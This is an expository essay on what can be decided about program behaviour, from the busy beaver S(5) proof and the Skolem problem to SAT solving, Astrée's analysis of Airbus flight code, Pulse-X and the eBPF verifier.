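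No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem: any n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never stop. But a person can still work out S(n) for a particular n by determining whether each n-state machine ever stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. They left open whether any other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

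*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration's proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most differ only in entries that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The proof therefore starts with an almost empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and then branches into one machine for each way of filling that entry in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

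To settle them, the collaboration wrote programs called deciders. A decider takes a Turing machine and answers HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). The halting theorem doesn't rule out deciders, because they may answer UNKNOWN. The table gives the number of machines each method settled in the final proof.

| Method | How it works | Machines settled |
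|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | Runs the machine for a limited time and looks for a stop or a repeating pattern | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram closed position set | Keeps track of the cells near the head and of which short strings occur further out | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated word list | Describes the tape as repeated blocks and treats all large numbers of repeats alike | 6,577 |
| Finite automata reduction | Checks a simple pattern recogniser that accepts every situation leading to a stop and rejects the start | 23 |
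| Weighted finite automata reduction | Uses recognisers that also keep a running total | 17 |
| Long simulation | Runs the machine until it stops | 183 |
| Individual proofs | One argument for each machine | 13 |
| Reduction | Shows that the machine soon behaves like one already settled | 24 |

Loop detection alone settled 96.7% of the machines. It finds all machines that return to exactly the same situation, and also those that repeat the same pattern while drifting along the tape, provided the repetition starts soon enough. Adding the n-gram method left only 6,837 machines unsettled.

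The n-gram, repeated-word and weighted methods share one idea. They describe a set of situations that is larger than what the machine actually visits but simpler to handle. If the set contains the starting situation, if every step from a situation in the set leads to another one in the set, and if no situation in the set is a stop, the machine can never stop. "The machine is always in this set" is what programmers call an invariant, a statement that stays true however long the program runs. (Finite automata reduction turns this round and describes a set that contains every situation leading to a stop.)

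Of the 48,379,894 machines that stop, all but about 12,500 do so within 130 steps, and only 183 last longer than 4,100. If stopping were a bug, a tester who ran every machine for 130 steps would have found 99.97% of the buggy ones. But the tester would have learned almost nothing about which of the other 133 million machines never stop, because identifying those required the deciders.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs that they run forever. Nobody designed any of them. Five keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation and would stop if that relation broke. Another five run two binary counters side by side and would stop if one overflowed at the wrong moment. One runs two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers and would stop if the two counts stopped matching.

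The last two are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, who listed them as unsolved in 2003. Skelet #1 falls into a repeating pattern, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than 10^35 years to reach that point, so collaborators found the pattern with a simulator that skips over long stretches of steps. Skelet #17, the last machine to be solved, rearranges a list of numbers by complicated rules, and its formal proof takes almost 7,000 lines.

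Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the entire argument, including the list of machines. Anyone who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file to see what it proved. The collaboration completed the work in 2024, disproving the mathematician Allen Brady's 1990 prediction that nobody would ever prove this value.

### Six states

The same way of listing machines gives about 33 billion machines with six states. By 2025 the collaboration had settled all but about 1,214 of these, using better deciders and about 2,000 individual proofs.

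One machine they settled, the current record holder, stops only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in ordinary notation. If stopping were a bug, this program would have a bug that people have proved exists but that no test could ever reach.

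The most famous unsettled machine is Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a few lines of arithmetic. The procedure starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, the counter goes up by 2. If it is odd, the counter goes down by 1, unless it is already 0, in which case the machine stops. The number is then multiplied by 1.5 and rounded down, and the procedure repeats. The number goes 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the counter goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. No one has proved whether the machine ever stops.

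Antihydra almost certainly never stops. Suppose its numbers are odd or even at random, like coin tosses, and let p be the chance that its counter ever drops one below its present level. Half the time the counter drops at once. The other half, it first rises by 2 and then has to drop three levels. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, and the relevant solution is about 0.618. For the machine to stop, a counter at c has to drop c + 1 levels, which has a chance of 0.618^(c + 1). Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever stops below 10^−224,000,000, which corresponds to a counter that has already climbed past a billion.

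But Antihydra's numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved whether it halts. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz problem, which involves repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that bad probability models can predict with certainty that a machine will stop when it provably never does. They know of about a dozen other six-state machines like Antihydra. For one of them the odds are closer to even, with an estimated 3 in 5 chance that it runs forever.

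In November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described the six-state value as unsolved and said that finding it requires solving a Collatz-like problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). The prediction is partly a joke, because earlier ones like it all turned out wrong.

Turing machines with more states can encode well-known mathematical questions. One with 25 states stops if and only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Another with 744 states stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false.

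Another machine, with 748 states, stops if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that this machine runs forever. According to the busy beaver wiki, someone used an OpenAI model in November to find a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the wiki's account on Mastodon.

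### From tiny machines to software

The share of machines that resist the automatic methods hardly changes between five and six states. With five states, one machine in 14 million needed its own proof. With six, about one in 10 million has needed one or is still unsettled, though the automatic methods had improved by then. The difficulty of the leftover machines changes more. People found a computer-checkable proof that each of the five-state ones runs forever, while some of the six-state ones seem to need new mathematics.

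Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary software. A census counts every possible table equally, and most tables do something trivial, but people don't write programs by filling in tables at random. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will end, and that reason is often the invariant a proof needs. The collaborators had no such starting point for Skelet #17 and had to discover what it was doing from scratch. Human programs are therefore probably easier to analyse than one would expect from their size.

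Other differences suggest that real programs are harder to analyze than the machines in the census. The census covers only whether each machine stops when started on a blank tape, while real programs take many inputs and have to meet specifications that cover much more than stopping. Real programs are also far larger than six-state machines, and the leftover machines were hard because of their size. Hard programs are easy to write. Antihydra's rule fits into about ten lines of Python, and deciding whether that program ever stops is as hard as deciding whether the Turing machine does.

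## Programs whose behaviour can be calculated exactly

The following loop writes to an array called `buffer`, each time at a position further along:

```
x = 1
while True:
    buffer[x] = 0
    x = 3*x + 1
```

After n steps, x is 3^n times its starting value plus (3^n − 1)/2. This formula holds for n = 0, and tripling it and adding 1 gives the same formula with n + 1 in place of n, so it holds for every n. Suppose the buffer has a million places, numbered 0 to 999,999. If x starts at 1, it is 797,161 after 12 steps and 2,391,484 after 13, so the fourteenth write is the first one outside the buffer. For a buffer with B places and any non-negative starting value s, the first write outside the buffer comes after n steps, where n is the smallest whole number for which 3^n is at least (2B + 1)/(2s + 1).

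The formula also takes little computation, because repeated squaring gives 3^n in about log n multiplications. Fewer than sixty multiplications replace a billion steps of the loop. The full answer would have about 477 million digits, but often we need only part of it. The last three digits of x repeat every 100 steps, so after a billion steps x ends in 001.

The loop could instead halve x when x is even, and triple it and add 1 only when x is odd. Starting from 26, x never goes above 40 and reaches 1 after 10 steps. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 at step 77 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. A buffer with 9,000 places is big enough if x starts at 26 but too small if it starts at 27.

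Any fixed sequence of branches still has a formula. For example, if x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, the loop takes the odd, even, odd, even and even branches, and these five steps turn x into (9x + 5)/8. But other starting values need other formulas, and there are about 14 quadrillion possible sequences of 77 branches. We need to know the branches to choose the formula, and nobody has found a general way to work them out without running the loop. For one starting value and one buffer, running the loop always shows whether x leaves the buffer, because with B places x either leaves or repeats a value within B steps.

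The Collatz conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. In late November, Evans (2026), in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, still treated it as easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, also lists it as open. The site includes a partial result from September, with a computer-checked proof, that below any large enough limit, at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For 26 and 27 that is about 34 steps, which is enough for 26 but not for 27.

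John Conway proved in 1972 that the general problem is undecidable. His rules multiply x by a fraction that depends on the remainder when x is divided by some fixed number. No algorithm can tell, for every such rule and every starting value, whether x ever reaches 1.

### Programs with finitely many states

Rice's theorem does not apply to some restricted classes of programs. The simplest are programs with finitely many states. Suppose two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each need two locks, A and B. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time. One thread takes A and then B, the other takes B and then A, and each releases both when it finishes.

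Each thread holds no locks, one lock or two, which makes nine combinations. A search that starts with all locks free and follows every possible move reaches six of them. In one of these, each thread holds one lock and waits for the other, so the program is stuck. If we change the second thread so that it also takes A first, the search reaches only five combinations, and in each of them at least one thread can move. This proves that the new version can never get stuck, however long it runs and in whatever order the threads run.

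The map of states also shows what can happen in endless runs. In both versions, it contains a cycle in which the first thread repeatedly takes and releases its locks while the second never gets a turn. If the specification requires that every thread get a turn, this cycle demonstrates a bug.

Programmers call this method model checking. The search takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and moves, but the number of states grows very fast as a program gains threads or variables. Twenty threads with three positions each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and forty have about 10^19, though the locks exclude some. Two 32-bit numbers in memory have even more. This growth is called the state explosion problem. One way to reduce it is to store a compact formula for a huge set of states instead of a list. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues used this in 1990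 to check systems with more than 10^20 states. It works well when the states follow a regular pattern, but no known method always avoids the explosion.

### Programs with a call stack

A function that calls itself can create infinitely many states even if its data are finite, because the computer has to remember every unfinished call. It keeps them on a stack, where the last call to start is the first to finish. Here is an example with one true-or-false variable:

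```
def visit():
    global busy
    busy = not busy
    if more():
        visit()
    busy = not busy
```

Assume that `more()` can return either value at any time, and that the specification requires `busy` to have the same value when `visit` returns as when it was called. We can't list all the states, since calls can nest to any depth, but we can list the ways one complete call can change `busy`.

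1. If `more()` returns false, `visit` flips the variable twice. So a call can turn false into false, and true into true.
2. If `more()` returns true, `visit` flips the variable, makes an inner call and flips it back. By what we know so far, the inner call leaves the variable alone, so again false becomes false and true becomes true.
3. The second round found nothing new, so the list is complete and holds for every depth.

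The list can't grow forever, because with one true-or-false variable there are only four possible entries. The amount of computation is therefore polynomial in the number of states the data can have, although that number doubles with each extra true-or-false variable. Microsoft's SLAM project applied this idea to Windows device drivers after replacing the drivers' data with a few true-or-false facts about it.

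The answer is exact for a stack of unlimited size. On a real computer, enough nested calls will exhaust the stack and crash the program, and the analysis above doesn't cover that. As Böhme points out, a formal guarantee holds only within a model of the system and under its assumptions.

### Loops with linear updates

The 3x + 1 loop belongs to a class of programs in which each step replaces every variable with a fixed combination of the variables, such as 2x − 5y + 7. With several variables, the multipliers form a table called a matrix. Repeatedly squaring the matrix gives the state after n steps, so the state at any particular step takes little computation to predict.

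Deciding whether the loop ever stops is harder. In 2004 Ashish Tiwari conjectured that an algorithm could decide whether a loop stops from every whole-number start, provided the loop has no branches inside and continues as long as a set of linear inequalities holds. Mehran Hosseini, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell proved this in 2019. Their proof doesn't give a way to decide whether a loop stops from one particular start. To show that a loop sometimes runs forever, an algorithm can pick a start whose behaviour is easy to analyse, but the start we are asked about may be a borderline case.

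For linear programs with branches, an algorithm can find useful invariants. Here s and k both start at 0:

```
while more():
    if up():
        s, k = s + 2*k + 1, k + 1
    else:
        s, k = s - 2*k + 1, k - 1
```

Both branches keep s equal to k², because (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1 and (k − 1)² = k² − 2k + 1. This holds whatever order the branches run in, so s can never be negative. In 2018 Ehud Hrushovski, Ouaknine, Amaury Pouly and Worrell published an algorithm that finds every polynomial equation of this kind. A method that Michael Karr described in 1976 is much faster but finds only linear equations. Both methods treat every branch as possible at any time, so they may miss an equation that holds only because some condition keeps the program out of a branch.

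### The Skolem problem

Here is a linear loop with three variables and no branches:

```
a, b, c = -3, -2, 8
while a != 0:
    a, b, c = b, c, 2*c - 4*b + 4*a
```

The value of `a` goes −3, −2, 8, 12, −16, −48, 16, 160 and keeps swinging between positive and negative numbers of growing size. After 37 steps it is −3,456,106,496, and after 38 it is 0, so the loop stops. The numbers come from a sequence that Jean Berstel found. Mathematicians have proved that the sequence contains no later zeros, so if we start the loop again from the values just after this one, it will run forever.

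The Skolem problem is to decide whether any given sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of the previous few contains a 0. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) describes an equivalent problem, deciding whether an integer linear loop like this one terminates. Running the loop will find a zero if there is one, so the only difficulty is proving that there isn't one. Remainders are sometimes enough to prove this. For example, a number of the form 3x + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it can't be 0. Remainders can't prove that Berstel's sequence has no zeros after its last known one, because terms with a remainder of 0 keep appearing whatever number we divide by.

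The Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem shows that, apart from easily separated special cases, such a sequence has only finitely many zeros, but it doesn't give a position after which we can stop looking for them. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that a proof that large zeros don't exist would solve the problem.

A sequence's order is the number of previous terms used to calculate each new one. Berstel's sequence has order 3. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), the problem of whether a sequence contains a zero is decidable up to order 4 and open from order 5. For order 4, *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) reports a fast randomised method for sequences of fractions. It never misses a zero but may report one that isn't there, and repeating it makes that error as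 unlikely as we want.

An algorithm for every order exists if a strong conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true. The paper on twisted rational zeros calls that algorithm impractical and adds that it might run forever or return a wrong answer if the conjecture is false. Another approach checks only some positions in the sequence. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) describes infinite sets of positions for which an algorithm can always tell whether a zero falls in the set. The first such set had a density of zero. A later one contains a positive share of all positions but works only for sequences of a simpler type.

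Asking whether x always stays at or below a buffer limit B is the same as asking whether B − x is ever negative. For linear sequences this is the Positivity Problem. It is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, because if we square every term of a linear sequence of whole numbers and subtract 1, the new sequence is also linear and has a negative term exactly when the original has a 0. So although we can calculate the state of a linear loop at any step, nobody has a method that always determines whether the loop will ever overrun a buffer.

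### Where decidability ends

Each class above becomes undecidable with a fairly small addition.

| Questions that are decidable for | become undecidable if we add | because |
|---|---|---|
| finite data and one call stack | a second stack, such as another recursive thread that shares data | two stacks can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape on each side of the head |
| counters that only go up and down | tests for whether a counter is 0, with at least two counters | two counters can imitate any Turing machine |
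| linear updates with free branches | branches that depend on whether two variables are equal | these tests allow a program to build counters with a test for 0 |
| a fixed number of memory cells | pointers (variables that hold addresses) and unlimited new cells | a chain of cells can serve as a tape |

Surprisingly, two counters are enough. A stack of 0s and 1s can be read as a binary number, so two stacks and some working space fit into three counters, a, b and c. A program can store all three as the single number 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. Doubling that number adds 1 to a, dividing it by 3 takes 1 from b, and a is 0 exactly when the number is odd. The second counter is used to do the multiplications one unit at a time. Marvin Minsky published this result in the 1960s. It involves the same kind of arithmetic as the Collatz rule, multiplying by fixed numbers and branching on divisibility, which helps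 explain why Conway's generalisation of that rule is undecidable.

William Landi and Ganesan Ramalingam proved in the early 1990s that no algorithm can always tell whether two pointers might hold the same address, even if it is allowed to assume that every branch can be taken.

A decidable question can also take too much computation to answer in practice. Without the test for 0, one can decide whether a program with any number of counters can reach a given state. But in 2021 Jérôme Leroux, and separately Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved that the computation required in the worst case grows faster than any tower of powers.

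### Checking the first k steps

If a program lies beyond these boundaries, or has too many states to search, we can still check whether it can fail within its first k steps. Bounded checking unrolls each loop k times, turns the result into a logical formula and passes the formula to a program called a solver.

Take the Collatz rule again, with a buffer of 100 places and a start between 1 and 20. For k = 5, the formula has unknowns x0 to x5 and three requirements:

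- x0 is between 1 and 20.
- For each step, either the old value is odd and the new one is three times the old plus 1, or the old value is even and the new one is half of it.
- At least one of x1 to x5 is 100 or more.

The only solution is x0 = 15, which gives 46, 23, 70, 35 and 106. With k = 4 the formula has no solution. This proves that none of the twenty starting values overruns the buffer within four steps, but 15 overruns it on the fifth.

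The solver treats each binary digit of these numbers as a true-or-false variable. Let p and q be the last and second-last digits of x0, and r the last digit of x1. If x0 is even, halving it makes r equal to q, which the solver represents as two clauses, "p or not q or r" and "p or q or not r". Bounded checking works on digits, so it can reproduce machine arithmetic exactly, including overflow. In the 3x + 1 loop, x should be 5,230,176,601 after 20 steps, but an unsigned 32-bit number wraps round to 935,209,305.

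Sometimes a bounded check is a complete proof. The tool can also use the solver to check whether any input could keep the loop going after k rounds. If none could, as in a loop that goes once through the 32 digits of a number, there are no later steps to check. For a loop without a known limit, the result covers only the first k rounds.

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. Suppose it guesses that d is true and then that a is true, and that the clauses include "not a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". The first two make b and c true, which breaks the third. The solver then adds the clause "not a", because a must be false whatever d is, and so it doesn't try a as true again after changing its guess about d. With thousands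 of variables, one such clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations. Vanhove (2024), in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning and its application to classical planning*, explains that formulas from industry tend to have structure that makes them efficient to solve, although there may be no fast method for all formulas.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

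Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. In the version called 3-SAT, each clause has three variables, any of which may have a "not" in front. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. Until October 2026, the best proven bound was about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is roughly 10^11 to 10^12 steps instead of 10^30.

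In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above 0. We can write a short program that reads n true-or-false values and crashes if they satisfy a given 3-SAT formula. Finding out whether the program can crash means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. If the hypothesis is true, every bounded checker needs exponential time on some programs of this kind.

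The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation on 16 October with no human input. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs in the proof language Lean.

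In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's exponent as a constant times n log log n/√log n. The factor log log n/√log n falls very slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables, before multiplying by the constant.

Worst-case claims about bounded checking that rest on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true for other reasons. The weaker claim that no checker is always fast now depends on whether any algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time. That question, known as P versus NP, is still open, and Fortnow says the new algorithm doesn't come close to giving fast methods for every problem of this type. For example, it doesn't improve on the best known methods for finding the shortest tour of n cities, because translating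 that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Bounded checking has the same difficulty. If we unroll the Collatz loop 1,000 times for a 32-bit starting value, the formula has at least 32,000 variables, because each intermediate value needs 32. Only the first 32 are free, so we could instead run the loop on all 4.3 billion starting values. An algorithm that cut the exponent from 32,000 to a tenth of that would still need 2^3,200 steps. In theory, the refutation helps most when a program has many unknown inputs and does little computation on each.

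Practical solvers have gained nothing from it so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the better of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Clause learning remains the better choice for any formula that fits in a computer, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning it uses needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one in each. A bounded check that contains such a counting problem can therefore defeat a standard solver, even though the answer is obvious to a person.

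## Approximate analysis and its false alarms

Most programs fall outside the classes with exact methods, and bounded checking covers only the first steps of a long run. Static analysis can still reach conclusions about every run if it gives up exactness. It tracks a simplified description of the program's state that includes everything the program might do, and usually some things it never does. Several of the deciders in the busy beaver proof worked this way. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory in the 1970s and called it abstract interpretation.

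### Intervals and lost relations

A simple description keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. Take this fragment of C, a language in which writing outside an array can corrupt other data:

```
int a[10];
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    a[i] = 1;
    a[i*i - i*i] = 2;
}
```

Inside the loop, i is between 0 and 9, and the array has positions 0 to 9, so the first write is always safe. For the second write, the analysis computes the index's range piece by piece. The product of two numbers between 0 and 9 is between 0 and 81, and the difference between two such products is between −81 and 81, so the analysis warns that the write may land outside the array. This is a false alarm, because the index is always 0. The analysis doesn't track that both products come from the same i, so it includes cases where one is 0 and the other is 81.

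An analysis that covers every real state is called sound. It never misses a bug of the kind it looks for, but it may raise false alarms like this one. By Rice's theorem, any sound analysis that always finishes must raise false alarms on some correct programs, so the practical question is how many it raises.

To remove the alarm, the analysis has to keep a fact that links the two products. It could let t stand for i*i and record that both products equal t. Their difference is then t − t, which is 0 whatever t is. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar trick. If x is between 0 and 1, interval analysis puts x − 0.2x between −0.2 and 1, but rewriting the expression as 0.8x first gives the correct range, 0 to 0.8.

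Rewriting helps when the relation is within one expression. To follow relations from one statement to the next, an analysis can store limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, such as x − y ≤ 5. A set of these limits is called an octagon, because with two variables it encloses a region with at most eight sides. The analysis time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes the analysis about eight times slower. Blanchet and colleagues had a program with about 10,000 variables, so they tracked these relations only within 2,600 groups of about four variables each. Only 400 of the groups improved the result.

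### Making the analysis of a loop stop

The analysis also has to work out that i stays between 0 and 9 in the loop above. Following the loop round by round would take ten rounds here, but other loops run for billions of rounds or have no limit. Widening avoids this by jumping ahead whenever a bound keeps growing:

1. At the top of the loop, i starts at 0.
2. After one round, i could be 0 or 1. The upper bound has grown, so the analysis replaces it with infinity.
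3. The test `i < 10` cuts the range to 0–9 inside the loop. Adding 1 gives 1–10, and including the starting value gives 0–10 at the top of the loop.
4. Another round starting from 0–10 gives 0–10 again. This range is therefore an invariant, and inside the loop i is between 0 and 9.

The analysis would take the same four steps if the limit were ten billion.

Widening can also lose too much precision. École Normale Supérieure's project page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, includes a program that repeatedly replaces x with 0.9x + 35. If x starts at 0, it climbs towards 350 but never passes it. Plain widening jumps to infinity, and since the loop has no test to bring the range back down, the analysis warns of an overflow. The remedy is to try a list of thresholds first, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The threshold of 100 fails because 0.9 × 100 + 35 is 125, but 1,000 holds because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35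 is 935. That bound is nearly three times too high but still rules out an overflow. No threshold holds for the 3x + 1 loop, which does overflow.

### Astrée and the Airbus code

Astrée is a sound analyser for C that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero, overflow and writing outside an array. Users don't have to write a specification for these errors, because the rules of C already exclude them.

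The main obstacle was false alarms. According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise them on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would leave a thousand alarms to check by hand in a program with 100,000 operations.

Blanchet and colleagues therefore fitted the analyser to one family of programs. They started with a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so nearly every alarm had to be false. They traced alarms back to their causes, improved the analyser and ran it again. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions. In November 2003 Astrée proved in 80 minutes that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, had no run-time errors. Analysing the control code of the larger A380 took 14 hours and again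 produced no false alarms, according to the control engineers' society IEEE CSS (2019).

Airbus engineers could do the last part of the fitting themselves. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris report that the analyzer raised 467 alarms on its first run on a program of about 200,000 lines. In one common routine, Astrée was widening too often, which inflated the ranges until they overflowed. After the developers added an option to widen less often, 327 alarms remained.

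Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had not kept track of the two entries being neighbours, so it allowed for a difference of 0. This is the same problem as i*i − i*i, in real code. The engineers added a few lines that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately, which left 11 alarms.

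One of the 11 alarms was real. The code checked that two hardware inputs were both at least 25, then read them again and divided by their sum. The inputs could change between the two readings, so the sum could be 0. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

Several features of this code suited the method:

- A tool generated most of it from engineers' diagrams. The same patterns kept recurring, so one improvement to the analyser could remove dozens or hundreds of alarms.
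- Each program is one endless loop that reads inputs, computes, writes outputs and waits for the next clock tick.
- It has no recursion and never requests new memory while running, two of the features that make programs hard to analyse exactly. Feret (2013), one of Astrée's developers, also lists mostly fixed data among the simplifying aspects.
- Engineers could state the range of each input and the longest time the program would run, which rules out overflow in many counters.

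The hardest part was the digital filters, which smooth signals from sensors. Intervals and octagons could not bound their values at all. But control engineers design filters to be stable, and the mathematics of stability gives an invariant, an ellipse that the values never leave. In Wolfram's terms, the filters were a pocket of reducibility, but Astrée could not exploit it until the developers programmed it to look for such ellipses.

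*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that Astrée cannot analyse most C programs precisely and efficiently. Miné's *AstréeA* describes a version for avionics programs with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines. This version must allow for every order in which the threads might run. It gave tens of thousands of alarms at first and still gave about a thousand after much refinement.

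If the analyzer raises no alarms and the stated input ranges are right, the program has no run-time errors, but it can still have other bugs. For example, a formula that steers the plane the wrong way raises no alarm if it doesn't overflow.

### Reporting only real bugs

A developer who wants to find bugs rather than prove their absence may prefer the opposite approximation, in which the analysis covers only some of the possible runs and no impossible ones. It misses bugs, but every bug it reports should be real. It would report nothing on the loop above, because no run writes outside the array.

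*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) presents Pulse-X, which looks for memory errors in C programs, such as leaks and uses of a null pointer (an address that points to nothing). Pulse-X follows each loop for a limited number of rounds and drops the remaining paths. Dropping paths cannot create a false alarm, so Pulse-X needs no invariants or widening.

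Pulse-X analyzes each function separately and records what it can do. This makes it fast, but it can be unclear which errors count as bugs. A function that stores 10 at whatever address it receives will crash if the address is null, but its author probably assumed that nobody would call it that way. Pulse-X therefore reports a null-pointer error only if it can happen however the function is called, or if it occurs in the main program. If another function always passes a null address, Pulse-X reports the error there. It reports all the memory leaks it finds, since a leak is rarely the caller's fault.

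Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on a test version of OpenSSL 3.0.0, a widely used encryption library. The run took 16 minutes of computing time and produced 30 reports. The team judged 15 to be real bugs, 5 to be possible bugs and 10 to be probable false alarms. OpenSSL's maintainers agreed that all 15 were real and accepted the fixes. A maintainer had first thought one of the 15 was a false alarm, remembering that the function involved stops the program when memory runs out. But the library had two functions with that name, and the code was calling the other one, which doesn't.

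Ten of thirty reports were probably false. This can happen because the theorem guaranteeing that reports are correct applies to a simplified model of C. The real tool has to guess what functions do when it can't see their code, and it calculates with fractions of unlimited size instead of machine integers.

Pulse-X also misses many bugs. Le and colleagues compared it with Infer, an analyser that Meta uses, on an older version of OpenSSL. Developers later fixed 19 of the 26 bugs that Pulse-X reported and 39 of the 80 that Infer reported, but only 8 of the fixed bugs were on both lists. Pulse-X missed one known bug because reaching it meant passing 20 conditions and two loops, by which point the tool had stopped following new paths. A program may therefore still have bugs when Pulse-X reports none, whereas a run of Astrée that raises no alarms proves that the program has no errors of the kinds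 it checks for.

### The eBPF verifier

Astrée's developers changed the analyser to suit the programs, whereas people writing programs for Linux's eBPF have to make them suit the analyser. eBPF lets users run their own small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and administrators use it to filter network traffic or monitor a machine. Because an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, a static analyser called the verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects any it can't prove safe.

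The verifier follows the program path by path. For each of the program's 11 registers (the slots that hold the values in use), it tracks four intervals, one for each combination of 32 or 64 bits and signed or unsigned numbers. It also tracks which bits have a known value. If a number is between 2 and 6 and its last four bits are 01?0, it must be 4 or 6. The verifier rejects programs that might access memory out of bounds, follow a null pointer, fail to release a lock or run forever. It also rejects programs that take too many steps to analyse, even if they are safe.

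The verifier doesn't track general relations between registers, and *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that it rejects as a result. The program writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte space, then at most 800 − u bytes directly after them. The second write can't go past the end, because u + (800 − u) is 800. But the verifier has only two separate ranges, 0–800 for the starting point and 0–800 for the length, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. Octagons would solve this, but Cai and colleagues say that such methods take too much time and code to run inside the kernel.

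Small losses of precision can also cause false alarms. If a number is 1 or 3, three times that number is 3 or 9, in binary 0011 or 1001, so the second digit from the left is always 0. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) gives a correct program that the verifier used to reject because the verifier's method of multiplying lost track of that 0.

Most refusals seem to be justified, although complaints about them are common. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests. They attributed 191 to errors in the program and 44 (19%) to the compiler, the setup or the verifier. However, they sorted the cases by where the repair was made, so they could have counted a safe program as faulty if its programmer rewrote it to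 satisfy the verifier. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 such rewrites in popular eBPF projects. In 27 of them, the largest group, programmers split or simplified a program that was too complex for the verifier. In 22, they rearranged code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. The true share of unjustified refusals may therefore be higher than 19%.

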